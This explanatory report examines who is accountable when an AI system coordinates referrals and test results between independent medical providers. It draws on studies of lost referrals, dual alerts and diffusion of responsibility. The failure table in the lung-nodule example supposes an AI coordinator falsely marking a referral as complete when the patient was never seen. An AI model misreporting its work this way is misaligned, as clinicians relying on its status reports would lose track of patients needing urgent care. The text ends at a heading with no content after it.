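# Accountability gaps when an AI system coordinates care across independent medical providers

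## Who does what when care is split between independent providers

Care coordination is the work of fitting together the care that one patient receives from several clinicians. Much of it is clerical. Someone has to send referrals and records to specialists, book appointments and chase test results. Someone also has to reconcile the medicines, which means checking that different doctors' lists of what the patient takes agree. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a systematic review that found over 40 definitions of care coordination. The agency uses a broad definition, the deliberate organisation of care activities between two or more participants, including the patient, so that the patient gets appropriate care.

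Within one hospital, a shared record and a line of management support care coordination. Many patients, however, get their care from independent providers, which are practices, hospitals and clinics that treat the same patient but have no common employer or management. Coordination between them has well-known weak points. According to AHRQ's *Care Coordination*, specialists do not consistently receive a clear reason for a referral, family doctors often do not hear what happened at the visit, and patients are often unsure how to make the appointment.

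Companies now sell AI systems that do parts of this work. An AI coordinator is an AI system that passes information or arranges next steps between providers, for example by sending referrals, booking visits or chasing results. When it makes a mistake, the mistake may occur in a handoff between two organisations, and it is not obvious who would notice it or be accountable for it. The answer depends partly on who does the work today.

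### Who coordinates care now

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, reported in 2025 that no single person, role or organisation is responsible for coordinating care across organisations for people with long-term or complex needs. The National Health Service (NHS) employs care co-ordinators, but their job varies from place to place. The Royal College of General Practitioners told the investigators that it saw the role as administrative, and that coordinating care "does not mean in charge of the patient".

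Patients and relatives do the coordinating that no provider takes on. One man in his late seventies dealt on his wife's behalf with her family practice, a community care trust, a pharmacy, podiatry, psychiatry, social care and the local hospital. He described himself as the "hub". Her providers agreed that coordination was a problem, but none considered it their responsibility to solve.

This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, as it did for another family. A specialist hospital started a child on an anti-epileptic medicine and sent her home with ten days' supply, expecting her family doctor to continue prescribing it. The doctor would not, because the medicine was licensed only for adults. The local hospital, which was treating her for a respiratory condition, would not either, because it did not manage the condition the medicine was for. Her parents emailed and telephoned until the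 specialist hospital took over the prescriptions.

American evidence supports this. In *Care Coordination and Hospitalization in Older Adults*, Kern, Aucapina and colleagues (2026) randomised 400 older patients in New York with highly fragmented care. Half could get a care manager after a hospital stay or a doctor's referral, as usual. For the other half, care managers also telephoned in advance to survey them on how well their care was coordinated and to offer help. Of the 96 people who answered the survey, 45 reported a problem, and 36 of those 45 declined help, most often because they were already coordinating their own care.

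Emergency visits and hospital stays did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence about whether coordination works, since only 13 people in one group and 17 in the other received any coordination. The more useful finding is that the task has passed to patients, although the medical profession never explicitly decided that it should. Kern and colleagues recount that twenty years ago, doctors wrote each other detailed letters about shared patients. Electronic records encouraged them to assume that a colleague who wanted to know more would read the notes.

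### How many providers a patient has

The best counts come from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the share of patients who saw five or more physicians in a year rose from 17.5% in 2000 to 30.1% in 2019. Primary care visits stayed at about three a year, while specialist visits rose from 4.05 to 4.87. The load on primary care providers grew faster than either, as the Medicare patients of a typical provider saw 52 other physicians between them in 2000 and 95 in 2019.

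Later figures measure slightly different things, but they do not suggest a reversal. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports a slow fall in the number of primary care physicians billing the programme and a steady rise in specialists. Encounters with advanced practice nurses and physician assistants grew by 11.8% in 2024, against 1.7% for primary care physicians, according to the July data book from MedPAC (2026). A trade publication, 

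OPEN MINDS's *Primary care visit rates among Medicare beneficiaries declined* reports that primary care visits among patients aged 65 and over fell from 2.54 to 2.27 per person a year between 2017 and 2023. The starting figure is lower than the three visits above, presumably because the two counts define visits or patients differently, so only the direction of the change is informative.

Another way to measure fragmentation is the share of visits that go to the clinician a patient sees most. In the trial by Kern and colleagues, the median patient made 14 visits to 8 physicians in a year, and the most-seen physician accounted for 24% of the visits. The trial selected people for fragmented care, but about a third of the 33,828 patients assessed met its criteria. *Primary care redesign and care fragmentation among Medicare beneficiaries* evaluated a federal programme that gave 3,070 primary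 care practices new payment terms, data feedback and other support, and found that the most-seen clinician accounted for 28% of visits. Over the first three years, fragmentation changed no more favourably for these practices' patients than for a comparison group.

### Accountability, liability and the gap between them

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which calls that someone a "forum", such as a court, an inspector or a professional body. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement. For example, a surgeon is accountable when they must explain an operation to a disciplinary tribunal. Publishing error rates does not by itself make a hospital accountable, because it does not require the hospital to answer questions from anyone.

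Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone who did not cause or control the error. If a receptionist misfiles a letter and a patient is harmed as a result, the practice may have to pay, even though its owners never saw the letter. How the law divides this duty when an AI system is involved is a separate, disputed question.

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no party had both the duty and the means to prevent it, or when no party can be held accountable for it. Suppose a practice posts a referral to a clinic's old address. The practice had a duty to refer the patient but no way to tell that the letter never arrived. The clinic did not know about her, though it could have seen her at once. A court might still find one of them liable. Compensation would help the patient, but it would not by itself give either organisation a way to detect lost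 referrals.

### Many hands and many eyes

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens, writing about public bodies, lists four ways to assign accountability in such cases. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member on behalf of all, or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Most of these are hard to use when providers are independent, because the error spans several organisations and no manager oversees everyone involved. A forum can still judge each person's contribution, but it needs a record of who did what, and each provider holds only its own part of that record.

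Bovens uses "the problem of many eyes" to describe an organisation that answers to several forums, each with different criteria. In healthcare AI, the problem is also that none of the many overseers has the whole view. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that runs from the people who collect the data, through the AI company, to the hospital staff. Each link has its own authority, but no body oversees the whole chain, and the handovers between links are unclear. The clinician at the end usually carries the risk.

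HSSIB's *Patient safety across regional care pathways* (2026) examined a case without AI, a service in England that several organisations ran together. The organisations collected different data, did not routinely share it, and disagreed about how dangerous the arrangement was. The integrated care board, the regional NHS body that plans and commissions local services, had limited information about safety on the pathway. Staff believed patients were being harmed. The investigators found limited evidence of harm and could not tell whether staff were mistaken or the reporting data were too poor to show it.

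Bagave and colleagues propose three tiers of accountability:

- **Product:** each party answers for what it makes, whether that is the data, the AI model or the treatment plan.
- **Process:** each party keeps records of how it worked, which auditors can examine.
- **Decision:** clinicians and AI developers answer jointly for decisions about treatment, because the AI influences a choice that the clinician can neither fully control nor fully understand.

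They also want AI systems to explain their outputs so that the two groups can discuss them. They have not tested the framework in practice.

The proposal fits an AI system that advises on a diagnosis better than one that carries messages. A referral that never leaves the queue may involve no clinical decision, and an explanation of the AI's reasoning is of little use to a clinic that does not know a message is missing. The process tier looks more useful here, provided the records cover both ends of the exchange. Joint accountability also risks diffusion of responsibility, in which each person is less likely to act when others could act too.

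### The lung-nodule example

A woman goes to hospital after a fall, and a chest scan happens to show a lung nodule, a small spot that is usually harmless but can be an early cancer. The radiologist recommends that a lung specialist see her soon. The hospital sends the report to her family practice, which must refer her to a lung clinic. The clinic must then see her, but it has no connection to the hospital or the practice. One of the three uses an AI coordinator to pass messages between them.

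Follow-up of nodules already goes wrong without AI. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*, a systematic review, describes a study of 314 patients at a large US medical centre. Care departed from an evidence-based strategy for 22% of them, and 14.5% of that group received a delayed cancer diagnosis, compared with none of the patients whose care followed the guidelines. The review lists scheduling errors and poor communication between teams among the causes of poor follow-up. In a survey of 32 Nordic hospitals, *Adherence to guidelines for incidental pulmonary nodules* found that primary responsibility for following up nodules fell to different departments.

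A missing follow-up scan is not always a mistake. *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark* found in national data that more than 30% of patients had no follow-up chest scan a year after diagnosis, but some patients had died. Among patients who were alive and free of cancer after about a year, the later risk of lung cancer was below 1% for those who had gone without a scan. Across all patients, the risk of lung cancer within a year of diagnosis was 3.6%.

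An AI coordinator could fail this patient in five ways.

| Error | What happens to the referral | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | It stays in a queue. | The practice, if it checks for a booking. The clinic does not know to expect her. |
| Sent to the wrong place | It reaches a different clinic. | The clinic that wrongly receives it. The practice sees only that a referral went out. |
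| Wrong content | It omits the blood thinner she takes, which matters if she needs a biopsy. | The practice, if someone reads it before it goes. The lung clinic, if it checks her medicines with her. |
| Wrong urgency | It arrives marked "routine". | The practice, which knows what it asked for. The clinic, if it reads the scan report as well as the label. |
| Falsely marked complete | The coordinator closes the task, but nobody has seen her. | The clinic knows that she has not attended, but not that the practice's list says "complete". The practice could find out by asking for the specialist's reply. |

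An error in one provider's report can carry over into later ones. In *Reasons for disagreement regarding illnesses*, a German interview study that predates these AI tools, a family doctor said that hospitals recorded kidney failure in patients who were only dehydrated, and that the diagnosis was then copied from one report to the next with each hospital stay. An AI coordinator that assembles referrals from old letters could spread the same kind of error faster.

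Most of these are silent failures, meaning that the people who rely on a step get no signal when it goes wrong. Which failures go unnoticed depends partly on who hired the coordinator. If the practice did, it can check the list of outgoing referrals but not the clinic's appointment diary. If the clinic did, the coordinator may handle only the referrals that arrive, so the clinic has no record of one that the practice never sent. If the hospital did, the coordinator's task may end when the scan report reaches the practice, whether or not a doctor has read it. The developer, the company that built the system, may have logs of every message but not know which patients needed to be seen quickly.

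The patient could notice several of these errors herself, especially a missing appointment, but only if someone has told her about the nodule and how soon she should be seen. HSSIB found that people who cannot navigate the system may miss appointments or have their care delayed or forgotten. A coordinator that usually works could help these patients most. It could also lead patients who now chase their own referrals to stop, which would remove an unplanned check that many organisations rely on.

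## Referrals that never reach a specialist

A referral loop begins when a clinician orders a referral, and it closes when the same clinician has received the specialist's reply and acted on it. Doctors in the US made about 105 million referrals in 2009, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Closing the Loop* (2017). The guide divides the process into nine steps, with responsibility moving back and forth between the family doctor and the specialist. Seven are enough to follow a referral from end to end:

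1. The clinician orders the referral.
2. The practice sends it, with the reason and the relevant records.
3. The specialist clinic reviews it and accepts it, redirects it or replies with advice.
4. Someone books an appointment.
5. The patient attends.
6. The specialist sends a reply.
7. The referring clinician reads the reply and acts on it.

Most studies cover only two or three of these steps, so figures for lost referrals have to come from several studies. None of them tested an AI coordinator.

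### Sending the referral

*One in seven patients stuck in a GP referrals 'black hole'* (2025), by the patient representative body Healthwatch, reports a poll of 2,622 adults in England whose family doctor had referred them for specialist tests or treatment in the past year. It found that 14% had become stuck between the practice and the hospital. Of these, 71% found out they were not on a waiting list only by chasing the NHS themselves.

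The 14% covers all the referrals that Healthwatch's *Closing referral black holes* (2025) defines as black holes, meaning those that are delayed, lost, rejected or not sent. It is not a loss rate, because a delayed referral may still arrive and a rejection may be the right decision. The true figure could be higher, though, because patients who have not chased their referrals may not know that anything is wrong. The same definition gave 21% in 2023.

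In Healthwatch's *Referrals* (2025), 75% of people who had a problem with their referral reported at least one bad effect on their health or wellbeing, compared with 36% of people who had no referral problem.

A referral can also arrive without the information the specialist needs. *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes* (Esquivel, Sittig and colleagues, 2012) cites studies in which 20% to 88% of referrals did not clearly state the reason for the referral. That range is too wide to indicate the rate at a typical clinic.

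### Booking and attending

In *Closing the Referral Loop*, Patel, Schettini and colleagues (2018) analysed 103,737 attempts to schedule referrals from a large primary care network to 20 busy specialties in one US health system between July 2015 and June 2016. Of these attempts, 36,072 (34.8%) led to a documented completed appointment. Another 38.9% had no appointment date in the record, and the remaining 26% or so had a date but no documented visit.

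The share of patients who went without care may be lower than two-thirds. Some may have seen a specialist outside the health system, had a visit that nobody linked to the referral, or recovered before they needed one. The figure also counts referral attempts rather than patients, so one person could account for several. Patel and colleagues attribute much of the gap to long waits, distance and differences between clinics, all of which can occur without a message being lost.

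A larger and more recent study found smaller losses. *Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* (Erfani, Jain and colleagues, 2025) followed 247,187 referrals from within the Mass General Brigham health system to 39 clinics at one of its Boston hospitals in 2022. Clinics scheduled 69.2% of them, and patients completed 54.1%. The data did not capture visits elsewhere or appointments that staff had not linked to a referral.

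In both health systems, more referrals dropped out before booking than after. Many referrals of emergency patients to orthopaedic surgery also went unbooked in *Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients’ Follow-up*. Schedulers booked 163 of 393 referrals before the hospital introduced new urgency categories and 209 of 463 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

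In a study by Erfani and colleagues, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were less likely than commercially insured patients to complete a specialist visit. Their odds were 29% lower after adjustment for age, income, language, illness and other factors, and 43% lower if the health system did not run their Medicaid plan. The scheduling gap also varied widely between clinics in the same hospital, which suggests that how each clinic handles referrals matters.

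*A Health Records Review of Outpatient Referrals from the Emergency Department* (Prudhomme, Kwok and colleagues, 2019) examined a hospital in Ottawa where clerks faxed paper forms to the clinics or carried them over. Of 963 patients, 160 (16.6%) were lost to follow-up. The share ranged from 3% in ophthalmology to 50% in the ear, nose and throat clinic. Before their appointments, 92 patients came back to the emergency department with a related complaint, and 21 of them needed admission.

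*No Roadblocks* (Zinter, Burns and colleagues, 2026) examined two mobile primary care programmes in North Carolina, whose patients were mostly uninsured. One programme made 1,475 referrals, of which 67.6% were completed, 26.8% were authorised but not completed, 2.0% were awaiting review, and 3.6% were cancelled or rejected. The other programme completed 62.3% of its 1,011 referrals. Only about half of each programme's referrals were to specialists, and the rest were for tests, social care and other services. Some of the open referrals may still be completed.

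### Lost referrals and declined ones

A specialist can resolve a referral by answering a question by message instead of seeing the patient, but a count of completed visits treats that referral as a failure. Someone has to read the records to tell resolved referrals from failed ones. Price and Sewell (2016) did this for *Minding the Gaps* at a public hospital in San Francisco, where a gastroenterologist reviewed each electronic referral and could approve a visit, give advice, ask for tests or redirect the request.

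Of the 1,304 referrals in the study, 1,012 (78%) led to an appointment. Price and Sewell excluded 26 duplicates and cancellations and traced the remaining 266.

| What happened to the referral | Number |
|---|---|
| The specialist advised that no visit was necessary | 86 |
| The patient got an appointment by another route, or the record showed a decision not to pursue the referral | 96 |
| The patient received unplanned emergency or hospital care for the problem | 9 |
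| The record did not show what happened | 75 |

In the study, 75 of 1,304 referrals, or about 6%, had no known outcome. Counting every referral without an appointment as lost would put the figure at about one in five. The 6% is uncertain because, for 34 of the 75, the patient did not have a family doctor at one of the hospital's own clinics, so the reviewers could not check whether someone else had dealt with the problem. The study also left out patients whom booking staff could not reach and those who missed their appointments, so the 6% does not cover the whole referral process.

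The reviewers judged that 55 of the 75 had the potential for major harm. They graded how serious the outcome could be, not how likely it was. For example, they counted rectal bleeding with a normal blood count as potential major harm because cancer might be the cause, although a harmless cause was more likely. Of the nine patients who received unplanned care, five were harmed, two seriously. Price and Sewell could not clearly attribute any of this harm to a communication failure.

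Specialists required tests before booking 49 of the patients. Nineteen of them had the tests, but nobody updated their referrals, so the clinics had no prompt to book them. The system also automatically closed any referral after 180 days without activity. An AI coordinator that worked from the same status labels could treat a referral closed this way as finished.

Malpractice claims mostly capture cases that went badly, so they cannot show how often referrals fail, but they do show that some failures are very serious. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement cites 46 claims about referrals between 2006 and 2015 at organisations affiliated with Harvard. These claims cost $11 million in total, and 83% involved severe harm.

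### Whether the reply arrives

A referral is not complete until the referring doctor learns what the specialist found, even if the patient has been seen. Esquivel and colleagues cite studies in which specialists gave no feedback on 15% to 45% of referrals.

Primary care physicians and specialists disagree about how much information they exchange. *Referral and Consultation Communication Between Primary Care and Specialist Physicians* (O’Malley and Reschovsky, 2011) analysed a 2008 survey of 4,720 US physicians. In the survey, 69.3% of primary care physicians said they sent the patient's history and the reason for the referral always or most of the time, but only 34.8% of specialists said they received this information as often. While 80.6% of specialists said they usually sent their results to the primary care physician, 62.2% of primary care physicians said they usually received useful information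 from specialists.

The survey did not pair the sending and receiving doctors' reports on the same referral, so it cannot show what happened to any particular message. Some doctors may have overstated how often they wrote. Some letters may have reached the right building but not the right doctor, a possibility O'Malley and Reschovsky raise. In either case, sending a message is poor evidence that the other doctor has it.

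Electronic records do not seem to have solved this. In *Communication Gaps Persist Between Primary Care and Specialist Physicians*, Timmins, Kern and colleagues (2022) asked 4,754 primary care physicians the same questions in 2019. About 78% said they usually sent information, and between 65% and 68% said they usually received it. The samples are not directly comparable. Timmins and colleagues think communication is probably worse nationwide, because the practices they surveyed used electronic records more skilfully than most.

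A specialist's reply can also go unread. In San Francisco, no clinician opened the reply to 52 of the 266 unscheduled referrals. Forty of those 52 came from outside primary care, where the person who made the referral may not have expected to see the patient again.

### Why the figures differ

The completion rates look inconsistent until one compares what each study counted.

| Study | Setting | What counted as success | Share |
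|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | US health system, 2015–16 | A documented completed appointment, per scheduling attempt | 34.8% |
| Erfani and colleagues | Boston hospital, 2022 | A completed visit linked to an internal referral | 54.1% |
| Zinter and colleagues | Larger set of mobile clinic referrals, to 2025 | A completed referral of any kind, including tests and social care | 67.6% |
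| Price and Sewell | San Francisco gastroenterology, 2009–10 | An appointment, whether or not the patient came | 78% |
| Prudhomme and colleagues | Ottawa emergency department, 2014–15 | A record of a consultation or a logged appointment | 83.4% |

Ottawa's paper and fax system has the best figure in the table, but the study defined lost patients narrowly. Prudhomme and colleagues counted a patient as lost only if they found neither a consultation record nor a logged appointment, and they could not reliably identify patients who cancelled or did not attend. The patients also differed in that they had just left an emergency department, and about a third of them went to the two most reliable clinics.

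The larger problem is that these studies mostly left out referrals between independent providers. Erfani and colleagues counted only internal referrals. Prudhomme and colleagues excluded clinics outside their own centre because they could not see whether patients had attended. Price and Sewell excluded community clinics that did not consistently share the hospital's records. The Regenstrief Institute's *Closing the referral loop* (2024) says that between a third and half of referral loops stay open, and that researchers have published little on referrals to outside organisations.

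The evidence therefore largely leaves out referrals from a family practice to an unconnected lung clinic, as in the lung-nodule example. These referrals are probably lost more often than those between connected providers, because neither side can look up what the other has done, but nobody has a good estimate of the difference. A practice that cannot see the clinic's appointments will also record some completed visits as missing, so its own figures could overstate the losses.

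### Seven steps at 95%

A process with many steps can lose a lot of referrals even if each step usually works. Suppose that each of the seven steps succeeds 95% of the time and that a failure at one step does not affect the chance of failure at another. The share of loops that close is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

About 30% of referrals fail at some step. To close 95% of referral loops, each of the seven steps would have to work about 99.3% of the time. The 95% is an assumption, and real steps are not equally reliable. If booking works 61% of the time, as the appointment dates in the study by Patel and colleagues suggest, and the other six steps work 95% of the time, only 45% of loops close. Making those six steps perfect would raise that only to 61%.

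The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In Ottawa, losses clustered in particular clinics, and in Boston they were more common among patients with certain insurance. An AI coordinator that performed every step could correlate failures further, because one wrong address or misread referral could affect the booking, the reminder and the search for a reply.

A single system could lose fewer referrals overall than seven people who make unrelated mistakes, because its failures may be correlated. Suppose each of the seven steps would fail for 5% of referrals. If the same 5% would fail at every step, 95% of loops close. If the failures are independent, 70% close. If no referral would fail at more than one step, the failures add up to 35% and only 65% close.

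A failed referral is harder to catch when the booking and the check are prone to the same errors. Suppose that booking fails for 5% of referrals, and a clerk who checks the bookings overlooks 5% of the failures. If the two errors are independent, one referral in 400 fails without anyone noticing. If the same AI system does both jobs and checks the bookings against the same mistaken record, it could miss every failure, leaving one referral in 20 to fail unnoticed even though the workflow includes a check.

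A fault in a widely used AI coordinator could cause lost referrals at every practice that uses it, whereas a clerk who uses an old fax number affects only one practice. The fault might affect only one type of referral, and each practice might see too few cases to notice a pattern. Once someone finds the fault, however, the developer can correct it everywhere and may be able to search the logs for the patients affected.

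### What an AI coordinator has to beat

An AI coordinator does not have to be perfect to improve on a process that already loses many patients. But a single completion rate is not enough to show that a particular system does so. A developer that reported 70% could claim to have doubled the rate found by Patel and colleagues, or could look worse than faxed referrals in Ottawa. A useful comparison measures completion with and without the coordinator at the same clinics, with similar patients and the same definition of success.

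Declined referrals need a separate count. A coordinator in San Francisco could have raised the completion rate by booking visits for the 86 patients whose specialist had said they did not need one, but those visits would have taken appointments that other patients were waiting for. The 75 referrals with no known outcome are a better target, although finding them took a chart review.

Some referrals fail for reasons that no messaging system can fix. An AI coordinator can offer an appointment sooner, but it cannot add specialists or move a clinic closer to the patient. Faster booking also does not guarantee more visits. Bongers, Crotty and colleagues found in *Does a Centralized Scheduling Process Improve Referral Timeliness?* that central scheduling cut the time to schedule from 21 days to 15, while the completion rate in cardiology fell from 87.3% to 78.6%. They suggest that uneven implementation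 contributed to the mixed results across specialties.

The number of lost referrals matters less than which ones are lost and how long they stay lost. Losing a referral for a suspicious lung nodule is worse than losing several routine ones, and a loss that staff find in two days is less dangerous than one the patient discovers after three months. A trial that reported only the completion rate would not show either difference.

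## Test results sent to two doctors

Test results can get lost, just as referrals can. The best-known study of sending a copy to a second doctor as a safeguard found that clinicians followed up abnormal results less reliably when the system alerted two of them than when it alerted one. The study covered ordinary software at a US veterans' hospital, years before AI coordinators existed. The suggested explanation was that each doctor left the result to the other. If that is right, doctors might also leave results to an AI coordinator.

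### Results that arrive after discharge

Hospitals often send patients home before all their test results are back. When the results arrive, the hospital doctor has moved on to other patients, and the family doctor may not know about the test. *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (Roy et al., 2005) covers 2,644 patients who left two academic hospitals between February and June 2004. Of these, 1,095 (41%) were still waiting for results when they left. A physician reviewer judged that 191 of the 2,033 results that came back after discharge (9.4%) might require action.

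The researchers asked the patients' hospital and family doctors about 155 of these results and received 105 replies. In 65 of the replies, or about 62%, the doctors had been unaware of the result. They agreed that 24 of the 65 results required action, and that eight were urgent. Doctors who did not reply may have been better or worse informed, and the study could not determine whether the lack of awareness harmed anyone.

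The discharge summary, which the hospital writes for the next doctor, often does not fill this gap. American Medical News (2009) reported a study in which only a quarter of summaries mentioned any pending result and 13% listed them all. AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety website, reports that only 67% of the summaries identified the clinician responsible for follow-up. A doctor cannot act on a result without knowing that it exists, so an automatic alert is an obvious remedy, and alerting two doctors seems safer still.

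### The dual-alert study

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) studied a veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics, which shared one electronic record. When a radiologist marked an outpatient's scan or X-ray as abnormal and needing action, the system alerted the clinician who had ordered it. It also alerted the patient's regular primary care doctor if someone else had ordered the test. The alert disappeared once a recipient opened it, or after two weeks.

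Between November 2007 and June 2008, 123,638 imaging tests produced 1,196 alerts. Tracking software showed which alerts nobody had opened after two weeks. Reviewers then searched the patients' records for a response made within four weeks, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If they found none, they asked the clinician by phone. An alert sent to two clinicians counted as opened or followed up if either of them had done so.

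| | One clinician alerted | Two clinicians alerted | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 | 1,196 |
| Nobody opened the alert | 71 (12.0%) | 146 (24.0%) | 217 (18.1%) |
| No timely follow-up | 39 (6.6%) | 53 (8.7%) | 92 (7.7%) |

Singh and colleagues then adjusted for other differences, such as the type of test and who ordered it. The odds that nobody opened the alert were 2.02 times as high for dual alerts (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.36). The odds that nobody followed up in time were 1.99 times as high (1.06 to 3.48).

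Clinicians had opened most of the alerts that lacked timely follow-up (71 of 92), and the failure rate was similar for opened alerts (7.3%) and unopened ones (9.7%). Sixty-two of the 92 results raised the suspicion of a new cancer, and 11 patients turned out to have one. Twenty-four were chest X-rays showing a possible nodule, the same kind of finding as in the lung-nodule example.

### Where the idea of diffusion comes from

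Singh and colleagues suggest that the regular doctor and the ordering clinician may each assume the other is following up. This would be diffusion of responsibility. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested that idea with students in New York. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them the speaker seemed to have a seizure. The student could not find out what anyone else was doing about it.

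Of the 13 students who thought they were the only witness, 85% reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut off. The share fell to 62% among the 26 who thought there was one other witness, and to 31% among the 13 who thought there were four others. Those who did nothing still showed concern. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

The victim needs only one person to act. If each of n witnesses has a probability P of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Darley and Latané give this formula in a footnote. With their figures it comes to:

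- **One witness:** 85%
- **Two witnesses:** 1 − (1 − 0.62)² ≈ 86%
- **Five witnesses:** 1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%

The extra witnesses had almost no effect on whether the victim eventually got help, but they delayed it. After 45 seconds, a victim with one witness had about a 50% chance of having been helped, compared with zero for a victim with five.

Later research has narrowed the finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could make people more likely to step in. It also cites an analysis of security camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which bystanders intervened in about nine in ten incidents of public aggression. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, bystanders are better at calming such incidents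 when there are more of them and they coordinate.

People can also feel less responsible without becoming less willing to act. In a Spanish survey experiment, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, participants who imagined other witnesses rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower than those who imagined being the only witness. The two groups did not differ significantly in their stated willingness to help the victim or call the police.

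Two doctors who receive the same alert are more like the students than like a crowd in the street. Neither can easily see what the other is doing, and an abnormal scan in a list of messages does not look like an emergency. The comparison is still loose, because the students faced one sudden crisis and doctors handle alerts every day.

### Whether the dual alerts show diffusion

The hospital sent a second alert when a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the test, so dual alerts involved different clinicians, and probably different patients, from single alerts. Without adjustment, the difference in missed follow-up was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.17). *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a newsletter from Patient Safety Solutions, overstates the result when it says that sending reports to two physicians "actually doubles the risk" that nobody follows up. The adjusted odds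 doubled, but the raw risk was only about a third higher.

Adjusting made sense because only 3.0% of alerts from emergency medicine lacked timely follow-up, compared with 9.5% from primary care. Emergency physicians are not patients' regular doctors, so their orders probably made the dual alerts look better than they were. But a statistical model can adjust only for what the researchers recorded, and the type of case can have a large effect. In a companion study of laboratory alerts, *Notification of abnormal lab test results* (2010), the odds of missed follow-up were about seven times as high for a new diagnosis as for a known one. An unrecorded difference with a much weaker effect could account for an odds ratio of 2.

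Trainees could account for much of the gap in unopened alerts. They typically worked in the clinics for only half a day to a day every two weeks, and 94 of the 192 alerts for tests they had ordered went unopened. If all 192 were dual alerts, as the hospital's rule implies, 12.5% of the other dual alerts went unopened, almost the same share as for single alerts. But dual alerts still had twice the odds of going unopened after adjustment for trainees, so it is unclear from the published figures how much of the gap trainees explain. Trainees explain less of the gap in follow-up, where the same calculation gives 8.2% for the other dual alerts, compared with 6.6% for single alerts.

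The study also did not measure what the doctors believed. The best evidence for diffusion of responsibility is that seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned said, without being asked, that someone else was responsible. Overload is another possible cause. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examined investigations of delays in the veterans' health system, describes a covering clinician who received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. In another case, biopsy results went to a clinician who was on maternity leave and had no one covering for her. These failures would occur even if every doctor felt fully responsible.

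The study shows that the second alert did not bring the benefit expected from an independent check. If one recipient misses 6.6% of results, two recipients who each miss results at that rate, independently of each other, would both miss about 0.4%. That would be two or three of the 607 dual alerts, but the actual number was 53.

### Unclear duties and the collusion of anonymity

Doctors may also leave a result to a colleague because they think it is the colleague's job. In diffusion of responsibility, by contrast, people know they could act but feel less need to. In *Emergency Physicians' Views of Direct Notification of Laboratory and Radiology Results*, 65% of about 60 emergency physicians agreed that the doctor who orders a test should be solely responsible for telling the patient the result. The same share agreed that the primary care provider should follow up abnormal results, whoever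 ordered the test. A patient's care could therefore depend on one doctor reporting the result and another following it up.

Expectations also vary by test. *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening* surveyed 275 practitioners, and 70.9% thought that the clinician who reads a mammogram should tell the patient about an abnormal result. Only 7.6% thought so for low-dose chest scans for lung cancer. A radiologist who expected chest scans to be handled like mammograms might repeat the family doctor's call to the patient, but a family doctor who expected the same could leave a patient with a lung nodule uninformed.

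In 1957, the psychiatrist Michael Balint described a broader version of the problem, which he called the "collusion of anonymity". A patient passes from one specialist to another and nobody takes responsibility for the whole person, so doctors can make important decisions without any of them feeling fully responsible. These doctors act one after another, unlike the people in Darley and Latané's experiment, who faced one task at the same moment. Each doctor may do their own part properly.

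In *Lost in fragmentation*, Barends, Botman and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in interviews with 15 Dutch patients whose symptoms had no clear explanation. One woman said each new specialist raised possibilities the last had just ruled out. She assumed her family doctor was receiving their letters, but when she next saw him, he seemed surprised at how many specialists she had visited. These patients were unusually hard to diagnose, so the interviews do not show how common the pattern is.

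### When two recipients are better than one

Suppose that one doctor acts on 90% of abnormal results and misses 10%. If the system alerts a second doctor, and each now acts with probability q independently of the other, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)². Two recipients are better than one only if:

1 − (1 − q)² > 0.9

(1 − q)² < 0.1

q > 1 − √0.1 ≈ 0.68

Each doctor can therefore become much less reliable before the second alert does harm. If each acts on 80% of results, together they catch 96%. If each acts on 60%, they catch 84%, which is fewer than one doctor catches when alerted alone.

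The Houston figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. For two independent recipients to miss 8.7% of results between them, each would have to act on only about 70%, compared with 93% for a single recipient. Each doctor's follow-up may not have fallen that far, because their failures may have been linked. For example, both may have been busy in the same weeks, or both may have thought the radiologist's wording sounded harmless. If two doctors each act on 80% of results but always miss the same ones, they still catch only 80% between them.

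Experiments on double-checking give mixed results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. So a second person does not always help, but the Houston result is not typical of two people checking the same thing.

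### An AI coordinator as another party

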